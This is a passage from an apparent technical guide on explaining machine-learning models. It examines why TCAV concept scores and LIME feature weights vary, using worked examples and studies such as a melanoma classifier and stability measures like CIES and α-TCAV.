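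In photographs, CAVs become entangled when their concepts tend to appear together. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) reports that the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" are similar in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, because both usually appear in pictures of men. This makes one of Aslam and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They trained networks to tell blond hair from other colours in CelebA and found that the necktie concept had a TCAV score close to 1 for "not blond". They took this as evidence that the vector pointed the right way, since more than 99% of the blond people in CelebA wear no necktie. But a network that ignored neckties and relied on other signs that the person was a man could produce the same score.

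*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* proposes adjusting the vectors after training until they are perpendicular, while keeping each one close to its concept. This should help an analyst who wants to change one concept without changing another. But using the adjusted vectors to explain a network assumes that the network's own representations are perpendicular, and those of beards and neckties may not be. TCAV also tests concepts one at a time, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) argues that such methods cannot separate a concept's own contribution from those of correlated concepts.

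### Stripes on the left and stripes on the right

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures, because TCAV weights each position in a layer's grid of activations separately. If the concept set shows stripes only on the left, the CAV represents something closer to "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues check for this by reshaping the CAV back into its grid and measuring the length of the vector at each position, which they call the spatial norm. Positions with a norm near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity, whatever the image shows there. When the concept appeared all over the example pictures, the norms averaged over 30 runs with different comparison images were even, but the CAV from a single run could still have larger norms at some positions by chance.

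The same property can be used to test the network. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", then made separate CAVs for stripes on each side. For this class, the CAV for stripes on the left scored high, while the CAV for the right often did not differ from the null. The network's response to stripes therefore depended on their position, which is correct for this class but would be suspicious for "zebra". They found the same effect, but weaker, in a vision transformer, which does not process pictures with the sliding filters of a convolutional network.

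If position is irrelevant to the question, an analyst can remove it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues add up each channel's activations over all positions before training the CAV, which then has one weight per channel. In their test with dogs, different ways of computing the vector then gave very similar TCAV scores, and scores for the 1,000 classes centred more closely on 0.5. The "building" CAV was also much less likely to rely on the corners of the picture. However, an analyst cannot use such a vector to tell whether a network treats left and right differently.

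### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues used skin cancer classification to show how these problems combine. An earlier group had studied a skin cancer classifier using CAVs from a single layer. That group's data were not public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in a public collection of skin photographs. The network had an AUC of 0.91, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen lesion of another kind 91% of the time.

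Nicolson and colleagues tested two kinds of concept. The medical ones were features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular streaks, and came from a collection with expert labels. The others were a ruler in the picture, dark corners and dark borders. These are potential confounders, which might accompany a diagnosis in the data without being signs of disease. If doctors had photographed suspicious lesions with a ruler more often than harmless ones, the model could have learned to use the ruler as a shortcut. For each concept, the researchers had 70 pictures and trained 30 CAVs.

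With random skin photographs as the comparison set, the classifiers for medical features were 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when Nicolson and colleagues instead used photographs that the experts had labelled as lacking the feature. The classifiers for confounders, such as rulers, reached 80% to 90%, perhaps because a ruler is easier to detect than an irregular streak.

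Nothing in the TCAV scores for the medical concepts showed that some of the classifiers trained against random pictures were barely better than guessing. The scores were much the same with either comparison set. Irregular features still tended to score high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers.

The problem appeared when Nicolson and colleagues compared the CAVs. Regular and irregular versions of a feature have opposite medical meanings, so their vectors should point in different directions. But with the "absent" pictures for comparison, these pairs were often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessel structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular structures and zero or negative similarity with every other concept. With random comparison pictures, the pattern disappeared.

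A similarity of 0.11 is small, but its likely cause is troubling. Both vectors were trained against the same pictures, which lacked the structures, so each may partly represent the presence of the structures, or some other peculiarity of those pictures, rather than how regular the structures are. A CAV trained on irregular against regular examples would test the medical distinction more directly. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

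The confounders had better vectors, but their results were still unclear. The CAV for dark borders responded mainly to the top of the picture, so Nicolson and colleagues retrained the confounder CAVs with randomly flipped examples. Accuracy improved and more layers had significant scores, but the dark-border CAV still responded unevenly across the picture. They found weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. Results at one layer suggested that rulers raised the melanoma score and results at another that they lowered it, and the two layers' classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so TCAV could not show whether this network used rulers as a shortcut.

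### Checking a vector before trusting its score

Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks in addition to the usual ones for accuracy and statistical significance. Analysts should create CAVs in several layers, compare the vectors of related concepts to see whether the expected relationships hold, and plot the spatial norms to see whether position matters. Of the medical and computer vision papers they reviewed, almost none had made these checks, and the few exceptions had only tested more than one layer. Analysts should also remember that a positive score may come from an entangled concept.

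Testing several layers is the easiest check, but it can't detect a fault in the example pictures, because the same pictures define the concept in every layer. In the melanoma study, the medical concepts had largely consistent scores, and comparing their vectors revealed the problem. That comparison works only if the analyst chooses the right concepts. An analyst who tested only "irregular streaks" would have missed the problem. Similarly, testing "necktie" without "beard" would not show that the two vectors overlap.

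## Why can LIME give different answers for the same case?

LIME draws its perturbed samples at random, so two runs on the same model and input fit the surrogate to different samples and return slightly different weights. The weights can also change if the analyst chooses other settings, if an input value changes slightly, or if the model itself is uncertain. Knab and colleagues treat all of these as stability problems, and warn that someone who sees an explanation change may not know whether LIME or the model caused it. The cause matters because drawing more samples reduces only the variation from random sampling.

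### Random samples

A LIME weight for a table is a difference between two averages, so its random error follows the usual formula for such a difference:

$$\text{standard error} \approx s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_{\text{in}}} + \frac{1}{n_{\text{out}}}}$$

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of samples inside and outside the range, and s is the standard deviation of the differences between the model's scores and the surrogate's. The formula assumes that all samples count equally, which is nearly true with the default kernel. Of 5,000 samples, about 1,250 fall inside the range and 3,750 outside. If s is 0.3, the standard error is about 0.01, and most runs give a weight within 0.02 of its average over many runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

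An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a weight of 0.40, but it can reorder the small weights. Suppose two runs on the same loan applicant give these results:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Savings | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Age | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Years in job | 0.025 | 0.035 |

If the display shows only the top three features, the first explanation mentions age and the second mentions years in the job.

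In *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations*, Schulz, Poyiadzi and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) found the same pattern when they ran LIME 100 times on one small photograph divided into eight patches. One patch clearly had the highest average weight and another the lowest, but the order of the other six was unclear.

### Measuring agreement between runs

An analyst can measure stability by comparing the features that two runs select, dividing the number that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. The two top-three lists above share income and savings out of four features in total, so they score 0.5.

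Another way is to compare the coefficients, for example by checking whether the intervals around each weight overlap between runs. With a standard error of 0.01, a 95% interval extends about 0.02 on either side of the weight. The intervals for age are 0.01 to 0.05 and 0 to 0.04, which overlap. By this measure the runs are consistent, although their selected features differ.

Cosine similarity combines all the weights into one number. If a and b are the lists of weights from two runs, it is

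$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the length of a list treated as an arrow. The result is 1 if the weights are in the same proportions. For the two runs above, it is 0.9995, because income and savings dominate the calculation. A cosine close to 1 can therefore go together with a change in the features on display. The cosine also ignores size, so doubling every weight would leave it at 1.

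Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, use a measure that does reflect changes in size. They run LIME ten times with different random samples, calculate how far each run's weights are from the average weights, and divide the mean distance by the length of the average weight vector. The stability score is 1 minus this ratio.

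### How stable ordinary LIME can be

The random error is often small. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, 2026) tested LIME on eight tabular data sets, each with a neural network as the black-box model. With the ordinary linear surrogate, the average cosine similarity between runs was between 0.980 and 0.999. If the errors in different runs are independent, a cosine of 0.980 means the random error is about 14% of the length of the average vector of weights, and 0.999 means about 3%.

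These results are good evidence that LIME's explanations are not always erratic. But they are averages over many cases and cover only tabular data, and cosine similarity gives little weight to the small coefficients that are most likely to change rank.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the near-perfect scores largely to the linear surrogate's inflexibility. Their own more flexible surrogate, a decision tree converted into a neural network, scored as low as 0.816 on images of handwritten digits treated as tables. Their explanation is plausible because a linear surrogate estimates one number per feature from all the samples, so a few unusual samples have little influence. A decision tree also has to choose which feature to split on and where, and when two splits are almost equally good, a small difference between samples can change which one it chooses.

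An inflexible surrogate can also give the same poor summary of the model on every run. On California house prices, linear LIME had a stability of 0.999 but an average R-squared of only 0.297. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos go further and suggest that some variation between runs raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. This is less convincing, because variation alone does not help a user recognise which explanation is best.

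How consistent LIME's explanations are also depends on the model. Nanduri and colleagues report that the explanations were very consistent for a network that detects faults in power lines, and attribute this to the network's nearly linear behaviour. For a network that predicts the energy use of buildings, the explanations varied more for inputs near the boundaries between building types.

For a table, LIME's weights should change little between runs if there are thousands of samples, the kernel is wide and the surrogate leaves little of the model's behaviour unexplained. The order of the features will stay the same only where the gaps between their weights are several times the random error. Weights for images are less repeatable because the software draws only 1,000 samples by default. With the same unexplained variation, the random error in a patch's weight is about twice that in a table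 column's weight.

### Why a narrow kernel makes the weights noisy

A narrow kernel is meant to make an explanation more local, but it doesn't change how LIME draws samples. In a table with ten numerical columns, a typical sample changes seven or eight, and only about two samples in 5,000 change two or fewer. A narrow kernel gives most of the influence to a handful of samples like these, and the next run will draw a different handful.

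The software's ridge regression makes the problem worse because it minimises the weighted errors plus a penalty, the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty has almost no effect when the sample weights add up to thousands. When they add up to very little, reducing the errors hardly lowers the total, so the total is lowest when all the coefficients are near zero. The table shows approximate figures for the ten-column example.

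| Kernel width | Weight of a sample with eight columns changed | Sum of the weights of 5,000 random samples | Share of a LIME weight that survives the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 0.49 | 2,590 | Over 99% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 150 | 97% |
| 0.75 | 0.0008 | 15 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.0000001 | 0.1 | A few per cent |

At a width of 0.5, every feature appears unimportant, and the small differences that remain between the weights are mostly noise.

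Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, identify these tiny sample weights as a cause of LIME's instability. They show that the penalty dominates the fit, pulls explanations towards zero and greatly increases the number of samples LIME needs. Garreau and von Luxburg's theory leads to a similar conclusion. Their guarantee that the explanation's weights converge is weak for kernel widths below 1, and at those widths it is hard to use for tables with more than about ten columns. The default width for tables avoids the problem, but an analyst who narrows the kernel to get a more local explanation can easily run into it.

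GLIME solves the problem by building the kernel into the sampling. It draws more samples near the input and counts them all equally, whereas LIME draws many distant samples and then gives them almost no weight. In the ten-column example with a width of 0.5, this would mean keeping each value in its range 71% of the time instead of 25%, so a typical sample would change about three columns. Tan and colleagues show that one version of GLIME approaches the same weights as LIME with far fewer samples.

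### Different settings

A LIME weight measures a comparison that depends on the settings, so changing the settings can change the weight even with unlimited samples. In earlier examples, changing the kernel width reversed the sign of a weight, and changing from four ranges to five reduced all the weights to nearly zero.

The ranges also depend on the data that the analyst gives the software, which need not be the data used to train the model. In the income example, an applicant's income of 24,000 gets a weight of −0.07 because it falls below a boundary at 25,000. If the analyst used a slightly different group of applicants and the boundary moved to 23,000, the same income would fall in the third range and get a weight close to zero, even though the applicant and the model were unchanged.

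Other software can make different choices without the user noticing. Garreau and von Luxburg mention one package that sets the ranges separately for each input and another that uses no ranges. They also found that raising the ridge penalty from the default of 1 to 1,000 visibly shrank LIME's weights for a linear model towards zero.

For images, the analyst also chooses how to divide the picture. Schulz and colleagues divided one photograph of a bird into eight patches in two different ways and ran LIME 100 times on each, using 100 samples per run. The runs agreed more closely on the order of the patches for one division than for the other. Repeating runs like this can help an analyst see which division gives more repeatable results, but its patches may still cut across the parts of the bird that the network uses.

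### Small changes to the input

By default, LIME groups the values in a table into ranges, so a small change to the input affects the explanation only if it moves a value into another range. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the explanation can then be completely different.

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measuring this kind of sensitivity as the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, give the ratio as

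$$\text{Lip}(x) = \max_{k}\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x'_k)\rVert}{\lVert x - x'_k\rVert}$$

where φ(x) is the list of weights for input x, and each x′_k is a slightly altered copy of x. The largest ratio among the copies is the result, and a lower value means a more stable explanation.

In the income example, moving from 26,000 to 39,000 leaves the weight unchanged, so the ratio is zero. Moving from 24,900 to 25,100 changes the weight by 0.067, a ratio of about 0.33 per thousand of income. Between 24,990 and 25,010, the ratio is ten times as high. The ratio has no upper limit near a boundary, so the result depends heavily on which altered copies the analyst tries. Random sampling also inflates it, because two runs on nearly identical inputs differ by their sampling error, which is then divided by a tiny distance.

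Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare each row's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours in the data, using cosine similarity without dividing by the distance. Linear LIME scored between 0.654 and 0.976, well below its scores for repeated runs on the same row. Some of the difference between neighbours' explanations may be correct, since the model may treat the neighbours differently.

Văduva and colleagues propose a measure called CIES (Credibility Index via Explanation Stability), which counts changes in the most important features more heavily:

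$$\text{CIES}(x) = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

The importance w_j is proportional to 1 for the top feature, 1/2 for the next, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Suppose three features have LIME weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and a noisy copy of the input gives the same features weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. The weighted change is a quarter of the weighted size of the original explanation, so CIES is 0.75.

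Văduva and colleagues tested four kinds of tree-based model on data about customers, borrowers and employees, with 3% random noise in the numerical columns. LIME scored between 0.524 and 0.829, while SHAP scored between 0.808 and 0.973 and was higher in every case. LIME's lowest score came from a model that predicted which employees would leave. When they gave all features equal importance, LIME's score for that model dropped to 0.050, so the weights of the less important features changed much more relative to their size.

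The noise in the data probably did not cause most of these changes. The procedure standardises the columns before adding noise, so 3% means 3% of a value's distance from the column average. Such a small change would seldom move a value into another range, and if no value changes range, LIME's explanation should change only through random sampling. The SHAP calculation for tree models uses no random samples, which gives it an advantage in this comparison. The low LIME scores are still a problem for a user who runs the software with its default settings, but they are weak evidence about sensitivity to errors in the data.

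The choice of measure also affects which models appear stable. For SHAP explanations, CIES was almost the same for random forests (0.927) and CatBoost (0.924), which also combines decision trees. When Văduva and colleagues converted the ratio above to a scale on which 1 is best, random forests scored 0.839 and CatBoost 0.307. The ratio depends on the worst change in any feature, however unimportant, while CIES mostly reflects the top-ranked features.

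### Uncertainty in the model

Two networks with the same design and training data can make different predictions, because training starts from random values and processes the examples in random order. LIME's explanations of the same case can therefore differ between the two networks. This variation comes from the networks rather than from an error in LIME, so better sampling would not remove it.

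Schulz and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on the same set of altered photographs. In each run, they took the prediction for each photograph from one of five separately trained image networks, chosen at random. The weights varied even though the photographs stayed the same. The patches with the highest and lowest average weights were the same as in the test with random samples.

This design probably understates how much the networks differ. Each surrogate learns from a mixture of all five networks, so their differences partly average out, and the resulting explanation does not describe any one of them. Explaining each network separately would show these differences more clearly.

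Garreau and von Luxburg prove that two models with nearly identical outputs must have similar LIME weights. For a table with ten columns and default settings, their formula implies that if the models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01, the distance between their lists of weights is at most 0.14. But the models must also agree on the impossible rows that LIME generates, and two credit models that agree on almost every actual applicant might disagree on those rows.

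A bank that uses one fixed model can ignore this source of change when it explains today's decision. It matters when the bank retrains the model, or when someone treats an explanation as evidence of a pattern in the data and not only in that model.

### What a fixed random seed does

Software generates random numbers from a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, settings, model and input, LIME draws the same samples and returns the same weights, so an auditor can reproduce a published explanation. An analyst can also keep the seed and change only one setting, such as the kernel width, to see its effect on the weights without the added variation from new random samples.

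But a fixed seed repeats the random error in the weights instead of removing it. If the seed produces the first run in the loan example, age will always rank above years in the job, although another seed would reverse them. Any measure of agreement between runs will be perfect, even with only 50 samples, so the analyst has to try several seeds to find out how large the error is.

### More samples, and when to stop

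Drawing more samples reduces the random error. In the experiments by Schulz and colleagues, repeated runs agreed more on the order of the patches as the number of samples per run increased. Fitting more surrogates, each with the same number of samples, gave a more precise estimate of how much the surrogates disagreed but did not make them agree more.

Estimating LIME's weights more precisely requires more queries to the model. If 5,000 samples give two weights of 0.030 and 0.025, each with a standard error of 0.01, an analyst would need about 150,000 samples to distinguish them. For most purposes, the analyst could skip the extra queries and report that the two features are about equally important.

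S-LIME, which Zhou, Hooker and Wang proposed in 2021, keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that the choice of features has settled. It uses few samples when the choice is clear and many when it is close. If two features are exactly tied, sampling may never stop, so the analyst also needs to set an upper limit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos report a stability of 0.985 to 0.999 for S-LIME, but they describe their version as adjusting the kernel width, so the scores may not reflect the stopping rule.

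### Fixed neighbourhoods and prior knowledge

DLIME (Deterministic LIME) uses no random samples. It groups the rows of the training data into clusters, finds the cluster closest to the input and fits a linear surrogate to the rows in that cluster. Every run uses the same rows, so it gives the same answer. But the analyst needs the training data, and a small data set may leave too few rows for a good fit. The wine data in Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's test have 178 rows and 13 columns. If DLIME divided them into three equal clusters, it would estimate 14 numbers (13 weights and an intercept) from about 59 rows.

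BayLIME adds prior knowledge, such as an earlier explanation or an expert's estimate. In simplified form, for a single coefficient, it calculates

$$\beta = \frac{n_0\,\beta_0 + n\,\hat{\beta}}{n_0 + n}$$

where β₀ is the prior estimate, β̂ is the estimate from n new samples, and n₀ is the number of samples that the prior counts for. Suppose the prior estimate is 0.20 and counts as much as the new samples. If the new estimates range from 0.10 to 0.30 over repeated runs, the combined weights range only from 0.15 to 0.25. But if the correct weight is zero and the new estimates are near zero, the combined weight will be about 0.10 every time, which is stable and wrong.

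Bouyahia and Kalogeratos tested these methods on the same eight data sets. The table gives the lowest and highest average cosine similarity for each.

| Method | Repeated runs on the same row | Neighbouring rows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear LIME | 0.980–0.999 | 0.654–0.976 |
| GLIME | 0.987–0.999 | 0.597–0.962 |
| DLIME | 1.000 | 0.508–0.844 |
| BayLIME | 0.910–0.951 | 0.602–0.868 |

GLIME was about as stable as ordinary LIME, which is unsurprising because ordinary LIME was already stable on these data. GLIME's main advantage should appear with narrow kernels. DLIME's perfect score follows from its design, and ordinary LIME would also score perfectly with a fixed seed. DLIME was less consistent between neighbouring rows than linear LIME on all eight data sets, perhaps because two similar rows can end up in different clusters.

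In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's test, BayLIME was less stable than ordinary LIME on every data set, but they gave it a prior centred on zero that contained no information about the model. The test therefore does not show how much a well-chosen prior would help.

### Reporting the uncertainty

Analysts can also show the variation to the user instead of removing it. Schulz and colleagues resample the altered inputs, fit many surrogates and convert the weights in each one to ranks. Resampling existing inputs requires no new queries to the model. For each patch or word, they report the average rank and a consensus score. A score near 1 means that the surrogates agree on the rank, near 0.5 that the ranks are spread widely, and near 0 that the surrogates are split between high and low ranks. The user can then accept the top feature, ignore the order of the rest, or reject the explanation as too uncertain.

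Ranks are easy to compare between runs, but they don't show how much the weights differ. Two features with weights of 0.030 and 0.025 are one rank apart, and so are two with weights of 0.40 and 0.20. Intervals keep this information. Schulz and colleagues describe BayesLIME (a different method from BayLIME), which gives a 95% interval for each weight and reduces the number of queries by choosing the samples expected to be most informative.

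An interval based on random error does not include how much a weight changes with the settings. For the applicant who earns 24,000, an income weight of −0.07 ± 0.01 would look precise, even though moving one range boundary from 25,000 to 23,000 would bring the weight close to zero. The analyst can show this only by running LIME again with other reasonable boundaries and reporting those weights as well.

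## Why do TCAV scores change with the example images?

TCAV computes its concept activation vector (CAV) from example images, so a different selection of images gives a different CAV. Adding images makes the CAV more stable, but the TCAV score can still vary because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. Images from a different source can also change the CAV, and more images from the same source will not remove that difference.

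### A small turn of the vector

In the two-neuron example, the striped photographs had average activations of (5, 6) and the random ones (2, 2), which gave a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and a score of 0.75. Suppose a second set of random photographs averages (1, 3). The difference between the averages is now (4, 3), so the CAV turns by about 16 degrees to (0.8, 0.6).

| Zebra image | Sensitivity, first draw | Sensitivity, second draw |
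|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| D | −0.44 | −0.68 |

Only image C changes sign, but that lowers the score from 0.75 to 0.50, even though the network, the zebra images and the striped photographs are the same.

### The vector settles down

One measure of a CAV's variability is the sum of the variances of its entries over repeated draws. For the difference of means, a result in an earlier paper by Schnoor and colleagues implies

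$$\operatorname{Var}(v) = \frac{V_C}{M} + \frac{V_R}{N}$$

Here v is the CAV before rescaling, M is the number of concept images, and N is the number of random images. V_C and V_R measure how much the activations vary within the concept set and the random set, summed over all neurons.

Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept set fixed, which leaves only the second term. The variance is then inversely proportional to N, the number of random images. They prove that CAVs from logistic regression and SVMs follow the same rule once N is large enough, under fairly mild assumptions. The variance of any one image's sensitivity follows this rule too, because the sensitivity is the dot product of the CAV and a fixed gradient.

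### The score may not

The score depends on the signs of the sensitivities, and a sign can keep flipping long after the CAV has become fairly precise. Suppose each neuron's activation follows a bell curve across random photographs, with a standard deviation of 3. The table shows how often each zebra's sensitivity would have the opposite sign from the value it approaches as N grows.

| Zebra image | Long-run sensitivity | N = 10 | N = 60 | N = 300 | N = 3,000 |
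|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 0.04 | 17% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 0.02 | 43% | 34% | 18% | 0.2% |
| D | −0.44 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the number of example photographs rises from 10 to 300, the variance of the CAV falls by a factor of 30, but image C still has the wrong sign in 18% of runs. In those runs the TCAV score is 0.50 instead of 0.75.

If an image's long-run sensitivity were exactly zero, its sign would be equally likely to be positive or negative at any N. Wenkmann and Garreau call images at or near zero borderline points, and use them to explain why the variance of the score can stop falling as N grows. Testing more zebra images does not average this variance out, because they all share the same CAV. A change in the CAV's direction that flips the sign of image C's sensitivity also flips the sign for other images with similar gradients.

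Adding photographs eventually makes the variance vanish unless the long-run sensitivity is exactly zero, which should be rare in a real network. Image C does settle, but only after thousands of photographs, and an image with a sensitivity ten times closer to zero would need a hundred times as many.

### Images, tables and text

Wenkmann and Garreau tested these predictions on several kinds of data. For images, they used the network ResNet-50 and the concepts striped, zigzagged and dotted. For tables, they trained a small network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, with "male" and "female" as concepts. For text, they used a film review classifier based on the language model BERT and defined the concepts with lists of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. At each value of N from 10 to 300, they trained 50 CAVs on different random examples, and repeated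 the procedure ten times.

They then fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the variability of the CAVs. If the 1/N rule held exactly, b would be zero and 3% of the variability at N = 10 would remain at N = 300. The fitted curves imply that the following percentages remain.

| Data | SVM | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (ResNet-50, earlier of two layers) | 63% | 14% | 5% |
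| Tables ("male", first hidden layer) | 52% | 32% | 13% |
| Text (BERT, earlier of two layers) | 46% | 26% | 3% |

Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/N throughout. That fits the difference of means well but not the SVM, the default in the original TCAV software, which kept about half of its variability or more. Their theory describes what happens as N grows without limit, and they acknowledge that some settings approach that limit slowly. An analyst with 300 random images and an SVM may still be far from it.

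The scores were less predictable. These are the standard deviations of a single TCAV score, again from the fitted curves.

| Data and method | N = 10 | N = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Images, logistic regression (earlier layer) | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Text, logistic regression (later layer) | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Text, difference of means (later layer) | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Tables, SVM ("male", first hidden layer) | 0.48 | 0.32 |

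Under the 1/N rule, the standard deviation would shrink by a factor of about 5.5 between the N = 10 and N = 300 columns. This happened only for the difference of means. The largest possible standard deviation for a score between 0 and 1 is 0.5, so the scores for the income data at N = 10 were close to a coin toss between 0 and 1. Even at N = 300, a single score for that data is almost useless.

Wenkmann and Garreau also tested SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the film reviews. They report the same overall pattern in its 6th and 12th layers: the variability of the CAVs falls roughly as 1/N, but that of the scores often does not. They plot these results without giving fitted values. The image-and-text model CLIP behaved much like ResNet-50. With logistic regression, about 13% of the CAV variability in one CLIP layer remained at N = 300.

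In further tests on the income data, the choice of layer, the scaling of the activations and the strength of the penalty on large weights all affected how much the CAVs varied, but using more examples reduced the variation in every case. A stronger penalty also reduced it. This fits the earlier paper by Schnoor and colleagues, which shows that ridge regression with a heavy penalty gives nearly the same direction as the difference of means.

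### Averaging over many CAVs

The usual remedy is to divide the random images into batches, train a CAV on each batch and average the scores. Schnoor and colleagues call this Multi-TCAV, and it is what Kim and colleagues did in their 500 runs. If the runs are independent and each score has variance σ², the average of s scores has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(T_{\text{multi}}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{s}$$

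Averaging scores over several runs works even when σ² has stopped falling. Wenkmann and Garreau split 2,000 random images into more and more batches and found that the average score became steadier, even though each CAV was computed from fewer images. They therefore recommend many runs of modest size for a stable score. For uses that need the CAV itself, such as steering a model, they recommend a single difference of means computed from as many images as possible.

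Smaller batches make CAVs noisier, which pulls the average score towards 0.5. With 60 random photographs per run, image C counts as positive in 66% of runs and image B in 99%, so the average score for the four zebras approaches 0.66. With 10 photographs per run it approaches 0.60, and with 300 it approaches 0.70. It reaches the long-run value of 0.75 only with thousands of photographs per run. More runs make each of these averages more precise but don't move it closer to 0.75. Two studies of the same network can therefore report different average scores just because they used different batch sizes.

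### Counting smoothly

Schnoor and colleagues propose putting all the examples into one CAV and replacing the yes-or-no count with the smooth count of α-TCAV, in which an image with sensitivity S_i contributes Φ(κS_i/τ_i) instead of 0 or 1. The standard deviation τ_i comes from

$$\tau_i^2 = g_i^{\top}\,\Sigma_v\,g_i$$

where g_i is the gradient of image i and Σ_v is the covariance matrix of the CAV over repeated draws. A sensitivity that is small compared with τ_i contributes about 0.5, so a change of sign hardly affects the score.

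Schnoor and colleagues derive two values for the sharpness κ. With κ = 1, each image contributes the probability that its long-run sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score has the same average as Multi-TCAV with s batches, and its variance is never larger than Multi-TCAV's. For an image whose long-run sensitivity is zero, the variance is about a third smaller.

Image C shows the difference. Its long-run sensitivity is positive, so ideally it would always contribute 1. With 300 random photographs, the methods give these results:

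| Method | Average contribution of image C | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes-or-no count | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Multi-TCAV, five CAVs of 60 photographs each | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 0.5 (matches five batches) | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

These guarantees require each image's sensitivity to follow a bell curve over repeated draws, which is reasonable for large samples. The comparison with Multi-TCAV also requires equal, independent batches and a known covariance matrix, and Schnoor and colleagues note that an estimated matrix may not preserve the exact result. The probability reading of κ = 1 assumes that the analyst considers every value of the long-run sensitivity equally plausible before seeing the data.

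With the difference of means, the analyst can calculate τ_i² without estimating the whole matrix, which would be infeasible for a layer with 200,000 activations. The analyst takes the dot product of an image's gradient with the activations of each example, calculates the variance of these products within each set, divides each variance by the size of its set, and adds the two results.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten species, and 40, 160 or 400 examples. They redrew the examples 250 times in each setting and used five batches for Multi-TCAV. Standard TCAV scores varied most. α-TCAV scores with the matching κ varied least and stayed close to the Multi-TCAV averages. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so using α-TCAV should not alter conclusions about concepts with clearly different scores.

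They see these results as a challenge to splitting the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to split applies to the yes-or-no count, and in the bird tests a single CAV was also the least stable choice for that count, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. An analyst who switches to the smooth count can pool the examples.

The smooth α-TCAV score is harder to interpret, however. A TCAV score of 0.6 is meant to be a share of images, while an α-TCAV score of 0.6 could mean that 60% of the images respond clearly or that all of them respond too weakly to tell. The usual test against 0.5 also requires a spread of scores over several runs, which a single CAV doesn't provide.

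### Pictures from another source

Collecting more images from the same source cannot correct a concept set that shows the concept in an unusual way. Suppose the striped photographs come from a clothing catalogue and average (6, 5) instead of (5, 6). Subtracting the random average of (2, 2) gives (4, 3), so the CAV is again (0.8, 0.6) and the score is 0.50. This time, adding more catalogue photographs won't change the result. With enough photographs, an analyst using the catalogue becomes certain that the score is 0.50, while an analyst using the original source becomes certain that it is 0.75.

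Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the source of the example images matters. They computed CAVs for 32 concepts, such as ceiling, box and rock, in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They did this once with labelled photographs from ADE20k and once with those from Pascal, both of which are part of Broden.

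Each set of CAVs recognised its concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, where guessing would give 0.5. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. Even the two vectors for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.27, and the two for "rock" had a similarity of −0.02. In this layer, which has 512 activations, unrelated directions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so some of these pairs were no more alike than unrelated directions.

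Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors but did not calculate TCAV scores, so their experiment does not show how many scores would have changed. In the second-to-last layer, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1 for a class, and two CAVs 85 degrees apart could easily get different scores. They could also both score 1, if both have a positive dot product with the network's weights for the class.

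Some of the gap may come from the method rather than the source of the pictures. The CAVs were trained with logistic regression, which can tilt a vector away from the concept to cancel out other variation in the pictures, and that variation differs between collections. Chance may also contribute for rare concepts. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k's, so the ADE20k training set has only about 60 pictures with dogs. Comparing CAVs trained on two halves of one collection would separate chance from the effect of the source.

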